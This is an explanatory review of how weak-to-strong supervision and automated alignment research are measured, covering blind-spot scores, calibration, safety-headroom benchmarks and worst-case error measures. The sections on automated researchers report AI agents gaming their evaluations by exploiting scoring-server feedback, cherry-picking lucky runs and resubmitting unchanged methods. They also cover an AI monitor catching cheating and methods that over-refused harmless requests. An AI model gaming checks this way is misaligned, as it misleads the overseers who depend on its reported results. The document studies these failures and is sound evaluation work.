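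In April 2026, another group of researchers proposed a measure that requires only a supervisor, a student and a test set with correct labels. It doesn't need a ceiling or a second student for comparison. They too used pairs of responses. Let w and s be the probabilities that the supervisor and the student give to the response that people preferred, and let τ (tau) be a threshold between 0 and 0.5. The measure is:

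blind-spot score = student errors with s < 0.5 − τ and w within τ of 0.5 / all student errors

With τ at 0.25, the numerator counts errors where the student was confidently wrong, giving the right response a probability below 25%, while the supervisor was unsure, giving it between 25% and 75%.

The supervisor was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the student was a Llama model with 8 billion. The researchers used two datasets of human preferences about safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They took 15,000 examples from each and split them equally among training the supervisor, training the student and testing. They trained the supervisor with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce the preferred responses, or RLHF. The student learned from the supervisor's preferences through either SFT or reinforcement learning from AI feedback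 (RLAIF), which replaces RLHF's human raters with a model. The table shows the blind-spot scores for the four combinations of training methods, with τ at 0.25.

| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SFT | RLAIF | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RLHF | SFT | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RLHF | RLAIF | 45.7% | 7.3% |

Students trained with RLAIF scored higher than those trained with SFT in every comparison. The effect of the supervisor's training was less consistent. For RLAIF students, an RLHF supervisor was far worse than an SFT supervisor on PKU-SafeRLHF, but better on HH-RLHF. The student's training method was the same in both comparisons, so the supervisor's training must affect where the blind spots are or what the student learns about them. A developer couldn't conclude from either dataset alone that one kind of supervisor is safer.

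These students made between 2,339 and 2,802 errors on 5,000 test pairs, so their accuracy was between 44% and 53%, when guessing would give 50%. None of them had a high average score that could hide the failures. The experiment shows that confident errors can gather in a supervisor's blind spots, but not that this happens in students that have learned the task, which is the case that matters most for interpreting a high PGR.

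### Variance as a warning sign

The best candidate the researchers found for predicting the blind-spot score was the variance of the student's confidence. Across the eight combinations of dataset and training method, its rank correlation with the score was 0.93, where 1 means both put the combinations in the same order. Without the extreme case of 45.7%, the correlation was still 0.89. The covariance between the two models' confidence had a correlation of 0.60 with the score, which was not statistically significant.

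HH-RLHF is an exception. The RLAIF student with an RLHF supervisor had a higher variance than the one with an SFT supervisor (0.050 against 0.041), but its blind-spot score was less than half as high. The researchers describe their evidence as exploratory because it consists of only eight data points from one family of models. They didn't test whether reducing the variance would prevent errors.

The variance would be a useful warning sign because calculating it doesn't require correct labels. The researchers had the supervisor choose between the same two responses three times, with some randomness, and recorded the student's confidence in whichever response the supervisor chose. Suppose the student gives one response a probability of 90% and the supervisor chooses each response half the time. The recorded confidence then switches between 90% and 10%, for a variance of 0.16. If the student's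 probability were 60%, the variance would be only 0.01.

As described, the variance is high when the student is confident and the supervisor is unsure. A blind-spot error requires both conditions, so some correlation is expected. Such an error also requires the student to be wrong, which the variance does not measure. A student that was confidently right in all of its supervisor's blind spots would have the same variance as one that was confidently wrong. In this experiment the students were wrong about half of the time, so more confidence meant more confident errors. The correlation could be much weaker among accurate students.

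The published figures also appear to contain a mistake. For the student with the score of 45.7%, the counts of confident errors imply that its confidence had a standard deviation of at least 0.17 over the test pairs, but the supplementary material gives 0.117. It gives 0.291 for the student with the lowest score, so the two entries may be swapped.

### What the blind-spot score leaves out

The score is a share of the student's errors, so it can rank a much better student below a worse one. Suppose two students each judge 10,000 inputs:

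| | Errors | Blind-spot errors | Blind-spot score | Blind-spot errors per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student C | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| Student D | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 300 |

Student C has the worse score, although D makes 60 times as many blind-spot errors. A student could raise its score by correcting its other mistakes. All the students in the Llama experiment made similar numbers of errors, so this hardly affected the comparisons. But a developer choosing between students should also look at the rate.

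Raising the threshold τ makes the standard for a confident student stricter and the standard for an unsure supervisor looser. At 0.49, a student counts as confidently wrong only if it gives the right response a probability below 1%, but a supervisor that is 98% confident still counts as unsure. The highest score on PKU-SafeRLHF was 47.7% with τ at 0.10, 52.5% at 0.20 and 2.3% at 0.49. The same combination had the highest score on each dataset at every threshold, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Two separate thresholds would make the measure easier to interpret.

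Inputs on which the supervisor is confidently wrong are missing altogether. The researchers also calculated a broader score that includes them, and on HH-RLHF it reversed the ranking of the two RLAIF students:

| Supervisor's training | Supervisor unsure | Supervisor confidently wrong | Broader score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 16.2% | 7.6% | 23.8% |
| RLHF | 7.3% | 22.7% | 30.0% |

The student with the RLHF supervisor looks safer on the blind-spot score, but a larger share of its errors were confident ones that its supervisor could not correct. A human supervisor who is confidently wrong may be more dangerous than one who is unsure, because she has no reason to ask for help.

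Both research groups call what they measure "deception". *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a paper on negotiations between language models of unequal ability, takes Yang and colleagues' results to suggest that a gap in intelligence creates an incentive to deceive. But neither score provides evidence about a model's aims. The researchers behind the blind-spot score say that it doesn't prove strategic intent. A student that had learned a false rule would get the same score as one exploiting its supervisor's ignorance.

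### Confidence and calibration

A student can make confident mistakes even if it is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated student that is 90% confident on each of 1,000 inputs will be wrong on about 100 of them. If its supervisor is unsure about those inputs, all 100 are blind-spot errors with τ at 0.25. If the student makes another 100 errors elsewhere, its score is 50%, and an overconfident student could get the same score.

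Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit on how far a student's calibration can depart from its supervisor's. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and the actual frequency of the outcome. For yes-or-no questions, their result amounts to:

difference between the two calibration errors ≤ √(1 − e^(−D))

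D measures how much the supervisor's and student's probabilities differ on average, using Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the supervisor assigns a probability of 50% and the student 57%, the divergence is about 0.01. Even if D is no higher than this, the limit allows their calibration errors to differ by 10 percentage points. This guarantee is loose, since the two smallest supervisors in the experiments had calibration errors of only 4.2 and 4.9 points.

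In those experiments, which used GPT-2 and Pythia models, larger students tended to be worse calibrated. As the supervisor's size increased, a student's calibration error first fell and then rose. Training for longer improved the students' calibration but lowered their accuracy, because both moved towards the supervisor's level. GPT-2-XL ended up less accurate than its much smaller supervisor. Copying a well-calibrated supervisor more closely can therefore make a student's confidence more trustworthy while reducing the ability that weak-to-strong training is meant to bring out.

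Calibration error is also an average. If a student is overconfident by 40 percentage points on 1% of inputs and perfectly calibrated on the rest, its calibration error is only 0.4 points.

Even without correct labels, a supervisor's calibration can sometimes reveal that a student is overconfident. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker but better-calibrated model to adjust a stronger one. Suppose the weaker model always forecasts a 50% chance that an investment will double, while the stronger model's forecasts average 40%. The two models can't both be calibrated. If the weaker one is, the method is guaranteed to improve the stronger model's forecasts. In tests on language models with 8 billion parameters, it cut calibration error by more than 40% on common benchmarks.

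However, this method can fail on blind spots. Suppose a calibrated supervisor gives "safe" a probability of 50% on 1,000 inputs, and the student gives it 90% on half of them and 10% on the other half. The student's average is also 50%, so the two models' predictions don't contradict each other. Kong and colleagues prove that without a contradiction, no adjustment is guaranteed to help. The student could be right on 90% of these inputs, as its confidence implies, or wrong on all of them. Either way, half of the inputs would be safe, as the supervisor's probabilities imply.

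A second model may provide some of the missing information. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable one language model's answers were according to another. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure had a 73% chance of rating a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. But when the two models differed in size, the larger one checked the smaller, which is the reverse of weak-to-strong supervision. Even if a checker as capable as the student is available, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and a shared mistake causes no disagreement.

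Correct labels are thus hardest to replace on inputs where the supervisor is unsure. Bowkis and colleagues suggest running experiments on tasks that an expert can judge reliably and a non-expert cannot. The non-expert would stand in for the weak supervisor, and the expert's judgements would show how often the student was wrong where the non-expert's judgement is unreliable.

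## Choosing training methods by their recovery score

Burns and colleagues used PGR to compare a few training methods. In 2026 Anthropic gave AI agents the task of finding methods that raise it. This makes the score's omissions more serious, because trying hundreds of methods and keeping the one with the highest PGR favors methods that do slightly better on common inputs, even if they do worse on rare ones. In the software example, such a search would select the student that misjudges every change to the password code, because it does one point better on routine changes.

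Choosing the method with the highest score also favours methods that were lucky in measurement. Suppose 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.80, and each measurement has independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured PGR will then be about 0.93 on average. Testing the winner on fresh data removes this bias, but fresh data of the same kind contains just as few of the rare inputs.

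### Nine agents with one target

Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to raise PGR with one supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters), and one student, Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion). Both Qwen models had to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. The training data came from two collections of human preferences, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test set combined unseen examples from those collections (in-distribution) with examples from two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 (out-of-distribution).

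Each agent worked in an isolated computing environment that contained no correct labels for the student's training data or the test data. Agents could propose ideas, train models and read each other's findings. To test an idea, an agent sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after about 800 hours of combined work that cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction helped. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that without one, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human PGR.

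### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers then applied two of the agents' best methods to new tasks, in which the models judged whether answers to maths problems and solutions to coding problems were correct. They adjusted the methods' settings for each task but did not change the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where its score was twice the human-tuned result. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on coding. It relied on the student's answers from before training, which were much worse for coding than for maths.

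Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training infrastructure and data on which chat responses people find more helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives that method's PGR as 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have had a production trial.

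Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was how they elicited the model's own preferences. They asked it only for a one-word choice between two responses, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct the labels. This single attempt is weak evidence that such methods can't work in production, but it fits the researchers' observation that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

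### Higher scores without better supervision

Some of the agents' gains did not come from better supervision. On maths and coding, agents found patterns in the data correlated with the correct labels, so a student could score well without learning anything from its supervisor. Agents also selected training runs that had scored well by chance and exploited feedback from the scoring server. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries, and it recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

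The out-of-distribution tests didn't reliably catch the shortcuts. Some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on the out-of-distribution problems, presumably because those problems had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search only on the chat data, which was harder to exploit, and recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. They also acknowledge that unlimited submissions turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods rather than to judge the final choice. Limiting submissions prevented the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

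### Methods that favour confident examples

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. All five adjust how much each weak label influences the student.

| What the method does | PGR |
|---|---|
| Looks for a pattern in the student's internal activity that seems to track the truth, then trains mainly on examples where it agrees with the weak label | 0.93 |
| Estimates how reliable each weak label is, partly from the supervisor's confidence, and relies more on the student's own opinion where the label seems unreliable | 0.78 |
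| Keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's own sense of which examples are similar | 0.75 |
| Trains first on the half of the examples where the supervisor is most confident, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Softens the weak labels that the student learns least from | 0.62 |

Such methods could neglect the supervisor's blind spots. If a supervisor is unsure about every change to the password code, a strict confidence filter would drop them all, and the student would have to judge such changes from what it had learned elsewhere. The method with a PGR of 0.75 also prefers examples that have many similar ones nearby, so it would tend to drop unusual inputs. The study didn't test whether any of this happens. The risk also depends on the method. The one with a PGR of 0.68 eventually uses all the data, and the one with 0.75 prefers moderately confident labels to the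 most confident ones, which may reflect shortcuts.

Favouring agreement carries a different risk, which is that average PGR could rise while the labels for the password code get worse. Suppose that the supervisor's labels and the student's initial opinions are each correct on 80% of routine changes, and that their mistakes are independent. Both are correct on 64% of these changes and both are wrong on 4%, so 94% of the labels they agree on are correct. If each is correct on only 40% of the password changes, both are correct on 16% and both are wrong on 36%, so only 31% of the labels they agree on are correct, compared with 40% of the supervisor's labels before filtering. With independent mistakes on yes-or-no questions, an agreement filter improves a group's labels only if the student's initial opinions are correct more than half of the time in that group.

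But dropping a group's labels can help that group if most of those labels are wrong. When Liu and colleagues retrained on confident examples, worst-group accuracy rose even where the method tended to filter out minority examples, though they worked with image classifiers and used the student's confidence, not the supervisor's. Confidence filtering alone also can't explain the agents' high scores, because training on confident weak labels was one of the four methods that the researchers tuned by hand, and none of those scored above 0.23.

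The published results don't settle the question because Wen and colleagues report only average PGR, with no accuracies for groups of inputs, no worst-case measure, and no separate results for the in-distribution and out-of-distribution parts of the chat test. If the two parts had equal weight, a PGR of 0.97 could be the average of 1.04 on familiar data and 0.90 on unfamiliar data. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a third-party summary of the code's documentation, defines PGR by overall accuracies and mentions no group or worst-case measure either. But the code and datasets are public, so other researchers could repeat the experiments and calculate a blind-spot score, as well as accuracy for each chat dataset or each difficulty level of coding problem.

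### Safety headroom closed

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the same approach to ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). This time there was no weak supervisor. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for better ways to train a small open model. They weren't allowed to use training data generated by a stronger model.

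The score for each benchmark, "safety headroom closed", is also a fraction of a gap:

safety headroom closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The untrained model's score replaces the supervisor's score in PGR, and a perfect score replaces the ceiling model's. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to 1.0. Researchers don't have to train a ceiling model to calculate this, but a small model may be unable to reach a perfect score, so 50% could be close to the best possible result.

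Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three scores. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the overall score is zero, however large the gains on the others. But the score within each benchmark is still an average, so a failure on a rare kind of input can go unnoticed.

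The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the sycophancy method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, which implies less than 10% on the third. An ordinary average of the three would have been about 36%, rather than 26%.

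The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best score biases the agents' results upwards, and they don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

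To see whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues also had agents work on only one. The failure they studied was prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark the agents worked on, and 69%, 2% and −12% on three others. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and their winning methods had almost no effect, on average, on the benchmarks they hadn't worked on.

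Judging by a single jailbreak benchmark also favoured models that refused more requests. On one benchmark, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests had closed 80% of the gap, while the methods they accepted had closed 29%.

### Hidden benchmarks and audits

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers then used these hidden benchmarks to choose which leading methods to study further, so they needed another test for those methods.

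That test was Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and talks to the model for one, three or five turns. An AI judge rates the model's worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10 (most harmful). The chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. Rating the worst moment in a conversation is stricter than averaging over its turns, but averaging over conversations can still hide a rare failure. For example, a model rated 10 in one conversation and 1 in the other 99 averages 1.09.

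The audits also give some idea of how much a higher benchmark score is worth. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking:

| | Prompt injection | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Method near the bottom | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Method near the middle | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Winning method | 2.1 | 5.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the one near the middle, and the one near the bottom did worse than no training, despite its positive benchmark score. Because so few methods were audited, Chen and colleagues leave open whether the benefits level off. The small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn.

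The checks for side effects were fairly coarse. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced general knowledge, maths ability or instruction-following, but their sample sizes let them reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The earlier abstract described general capability as preserved, and the later one, more accurately, as "largely" preserved.

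In a separate experiment, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse on even one of the ten. This resembles a worst-group check applied to kinds of behaviour instead of groups of inputs, but it ruled out only two of 567 submissions. A limit on refusals of harmless requests mattered much more. For the smaller model, choosing by the combined safety score alone would have selected a submission that scored 48% but refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored only 22%.

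With similar checks in place, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is much more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4. But the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

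### The case for automatic grading

Both groups of researchers argue for working on problems that a computer can grade. A shortage of human researchers holds back alignment research, and in the August study an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Agents can try hundreds of methods if nobody has to judge each result. Wen and colleagues want to give agents well-defined problems so that people have more time for vaguer ones. They also hope better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help train agents to evaluate research that has no answer key.

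Bowkis and colleagues warn about errors that human reviewers miss. In response, Chen and colleagues also argue that choosing benchmarks in advance improves safety, because researchers then don't have to rely on anyone's impression of whether a method worked. Clear rules also make cheating easier to look for. In the August study, an AI monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported result. Most of the 39 were resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

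These are good reasons to let benchmarks rank methods, but people still have to choose the benchmarks and decide what the results mean. Bowkis and colleagues say that mistaken judgements about what results imply for alignment can cause undetected errors, and automatic grading doesn't eliminate those mistakes. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic also acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

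## Measuring the worst part of a test set

Evaluators who don't know which groups to look at can instead choose a group size, such as 5% of the test set, and measure a model's average error on the 5% where it does worst. This is the model's worst-share error. When losses are graded, it is usually called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a finance term for an investor's average loss in the worst outcomes.

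### A trap in right-or-wrong scoring

Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong. Its worst 5% contains 50 questions, the 20 wrong answers and any 30 of the right ones, so its error there is 40%. The result is the same whether the 20 mistakes are all about password code or scattered over every topic. For a share α and an average error e, the formula is:

worst-share error = min(1, e/α)

This worst-case error rate depends only on the average error and the chosen share, so it adds no information to the average. Using it to compute PGR doesn't help either. In the software example, the supervisor, student and ceiling had average errors of 30.3%, 12.8% and 10%. On the worst half of the inputs, all three figures double and PGR is still 0.86. On the worst 5%, all three models are wrong every time, so PGR is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

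*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for scores with more than two values. If the share of imperfect results is below α, the worst share contains all of them plus some perfect results, so its average is the overall average on another scale. System E in the table is the paper's example. System F has the same average but no complete failures.

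| | Scores 0 | Scores 0.5 | Scores 1 | Average | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System E | 4% | 8% | 88% | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| System F | 0% | 16% | 84% | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The worst 20% of results can't distinguish the two systems, because fewer than 20% of their results are imperfect, but the worst 10% can. This limitation matters in practice. Bourigault and colleagues compared two ways of allocating a limited number of test queries to language models that review answers, one aimed at the worst results and one at the average. On financial questions, where errors were rare, aiming at the worst results was clearly less accurate in 15 of 16 comparisons and never clearly better. On multiple-choice questions that the models got wrong more often, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes, aiming at the worst results was clearly better in 23 of 24 comparisons.

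The grades also have to reflect how much worse some failures are than others. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve reliability measures for AI agents. To calculate a safety score, they multiply how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, from 0.25 for low to 1 for high, and subtract the result from 1. They keep this score out of their overall reliability score so that averaging won't hide an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time. But that agent's safety score would be 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. Its score for harm severity, which covers only the tasks with violations, would be 0, the lowest possible.

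A scale with a fixed maximum can also make bad models look alike. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three language models rate the harmfulness of 11 models' responses to 901 socially sensitive prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten of the 11 models averaged between 0.96 and 1.00 on their worst 5%. On a logarithmic scale, the same ten ranged from 3.5 to 8.4. The logarithmic scale separates the models better, but it relies on an arbitrary constant, a millionth, which the researchers add so that a rating of 1 doesn't give an infinite result. With that constant, a rating of 1 for one kind of harm adds 13.8 to a response's score, while a rating of 0.99 adds about 4.6.

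### Averaging by attribute first

When answers are simply right or wrong, evaluators can average the errors over similar inputs before looking for the worst share. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, developed a method for this:

1. Choose attributes of the inputs that might matter, such as a patient's age or the length of a document.
2. Train a second model to predict the first model's error from these attributes. This is necessary because each test input has only one observed error, which isn't the average error for inputs like it.
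3. On separate data, select the share α with the highest predicted errors. Average the predictions, then correct the result using the actual errors on those inputs.

The result estimates the highest average error on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data and can be defined by the chosen attributes. Subpopulations can depend on several attributes at once, and nobody has to list them. But the attributes shouldn't be too detailed. If they identify every input and its correct answer, there is nothing left to average over, and the earlier problem returns.

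Evaluators can also set the highest error they would accept and find the smallest share of the data for which the model stays within that limit on every such subpopulation of at least that size. Li, Namkoong and Xia call this share a certificate of robustness. If it is 10%, the model's error is acceptable on every such subpopulation that makes up at least 10% of the data.

They tried the method on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. A simple linear model did about as well as three alternatives, even on the worst 5% of patients. But errors on the worst 5% were up to six times the average, which comparing only the averages would not have shown.

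In another test, different models did best on average and on the worst share. Four image classifiers identified land use in satellite photos taken before 2014, three with 61% accuracy and one with 59%. The least accurate had the lowest average loss, a graded score that penalises confident mistakes, but another model, CLIP WiSE-FT, had the lowest loss on the worst share. On photos from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was the most accurate, with 56% against 51% to 53% for the others. In Africa, where all four did worst, it scored 38% against 31% to 33%. This is a single comparison of four models, and earlier research had already suggested that CLIP models cope well with unfamiliar data.

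### Recovery on the worst share

The same approach works for the software example, with the attribute being whether an input is common (99%) or rare (1%). All three models do at least as badly on the rare inputs as on the common ones. The worst 5% of the test set therefore contains all the rare inputs plus enough common ones to make up the other 4%, so rare inputs count for one fifth of it:

supervisor's error = 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%

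student's error = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 12% = 27.6%

ceiling's error = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 10% = 10%

Recovery on the worst 5% is then (36 − 27.6) / (36 − 10), or about 0.32. The worst 1% contains only rare inputs.

| Share of inputs | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Ceiling's error | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30.3% | 12.8% | 10% | 0.86 |
| Worst 5% | 36% | 27.6% | 10% | 0.32 |
| Worst 1% | 60% | 90% | 10% | −0.60 |

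The student does worse than its supervisor on any worst share of the test set smaller than about 2.7%. If the highest acceptable error is 20%, the student's certificate is about 9.8%. The ceiling model meets this standard on a worst share of any size, while the supervisor doesn't meet it even on the whole test set.

These calculations are illustrative because no weak-to-strong study appears to have published a worst-share version of PGR. The results also depend on which attribute is used to divide the test set. If evaluators had recorded only the programming language of each change, and password code were equally common in every language, recovery could be 0.86 on every share.

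### Why the ceiling matters

Suppose the ceiling model also judges only 10% of the password changes correctly. On the worst 1%, the supervisor's error is still 60%, but the student's and the ceiling's are both 90%. Recovery is (60 − 90) / (60 − 90), or 1, a perfect score, because the large model fails just as badly when it learns from correct labels. Weak supervision therefore isn't the cause of the failure. The training data might contain too few password changes, or the test labels for them might be wrong. If the ceiling is 90% accurate there, as in the original example, the weak labels are the likely cause. The student is equally dangerous in both cases, but better supervision would help only when the weak labels are the cause.

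Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested privacy in weak-to-strong training. They measured how much of the emails in its training data a model could reproduce when given the opening words. Without privacy protection, the rate was 18% for the supervisor and 45% for the student. When both models were trained with protection, the rates fell to 14% and 26%. The ceiling was no better than the supervisor, probably because larger models memorise more of their training data. There was therefore no gap to recover, and a ratio would have hidden the fact that the student reproduced more than its supervisor.

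Each model may also have a different worst share. Suppose that changes to password code and changes to encryption code each make up 1% of the inputs. The supervisor is wrong on 60% of the password changes and 20% of the encryption changes, while the student is wrong on 20% of the password changes and 60% of the encryption changes. The ceiling is wrong on 10% of both.

| Inputs compared | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Ceiling's error | Recovery |
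|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own worst 1% | 60% | 60% | 10% | 0 |
| Supervisor's worst 1% (passwords) | 60% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Student's worst 1% (encryption) | 20% | 60% | 10% | −4.00 |

All three results are correct. The first is useful for comparing the worst performance a user might face, and the last for finding the supervisor's abilities that the student lacks. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) made both kinds of comparison. It tested two sepsis-detection models, each on its own worst-performing subset of the data, and then tested an existing clinical score on the first model's worst subset. Li, Namkoong and Xia dispute its statistical method, but their objection doesn't affect the reasons for making both comparisons.

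### New and borrowed measures

Researchers have proposed few measures specifically for weak-to-strong training, and most of those are averages. In addition to PGR, *Discrepancies are Virtue* uses an "outperforming ratio". To calculate it, researchers train a second copy of the strong model directly on whatever correct labels are available, then divide that copy's error by the student's. If the copy's error is 12% and the student's is 8%, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio below 1 means the developers would have done better to skip the weak supervisor. The blind-spot score and the earlier deception score were also designed for weak-to-strong training.

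Researchers have borrowed worst-group accuracy and the usual measures of fairness, robustness and privacy from other fields and applied them to weak-to-strong training. Worst-share error and certificates of robustness also come from other fields, but seem not to have been used in weak-to-strong training yet. CVaR is already a training target for language models in general. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that optimises the average of the worst cases instead of the overall average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one model trained to work at several levels of caution, which performed almost as well as models trained for a single level.

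Another popular measure is the share of tasks that a model completes on every one of several attempts. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave AI agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three when the agents had to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats success on every attempt as a direct measure of reliability.

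*ReliabilityBench* (2026) explains that if k attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k succeed with probability p^k. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would complete only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. Its actual score of 47.5% means it is very steady on about half of the tasks and much less reliable on the rest.

This is useful to know about an agent, but it measures consistency across attempts, not performance on rare inputs. A model that always misjudges password code and gets everything else right would score 99% on both single attempts and 20 in a row. For a classifier that gives the same answer every time it sees an input, as in many weak-to-strong experiments, the score equals accuracy.

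### The case for averages

Averages are less noisy than scores for the worst part of a test set, which is one good reason to prefer them. The worst 5% of the 901 prompts that Abhishek and colleagues used is only about 45 prompts. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% confidence interval for the average harm score was about 7% either side of the estimate, but for the worst 5% it was about 20%. On the worst 5%, 11 of the 55 pairs of models were too close to tell apart. The noise gets worse as the share shrinks. In Li, Namkoong and Xia's theory, the limit on the estimation error is proportional to 1/α, where α is the share of the test set being measured, so it is five times as large for the worst 1% as for the worst 5%. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that test results for small subgroups can be far too high or too low by chance, and that adding synthetic test data reduced the largest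 errors.

Noise can also make the worst share look worse than it is. Suppose a test has 100 groups of 100 inputs each, and the true error is 10% in every group. By chance, the five groups with the highest measured errors will average about 16%. Selecting the worst share with one set of data and measuring its error with another, as Li, Namkoong and Xia do, mostly removes this bias.

Measuring the worst cases may not change the choice of model. When Abhishek and colleagues ranked the 11 models by their worst 5%, the order was the same as for the averages except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped second and third place. They report in their abstract that worst-case risk differs more than twofold between models with similar averages, but the published scores contain no such pair. Their main example of a "decision flip" is a pair of models that rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

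However, the highest average harm score among these models was about 14 times the lowest, so it isn't surprising that the best models overall were also the best on their worst prompts. Rankings by average and worst-case performance could differ much more among hundreds of training methods with nearly equal PGRs. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best model's failures are acceptable.

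Wrong test labels are also a problem, because they tend to end up in the worst share. If 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will appear to have an error of 2% overall and 40% on the worst 5%. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 15 older benchmarks by hand, looking at every question that at least one of several language models had got wrong. In a sample of 300 school maths questions from the SVAMP benchmark, 27 were badly written and three had the wrong answer. These flaws accounted for 77% of the models' apparent errors.

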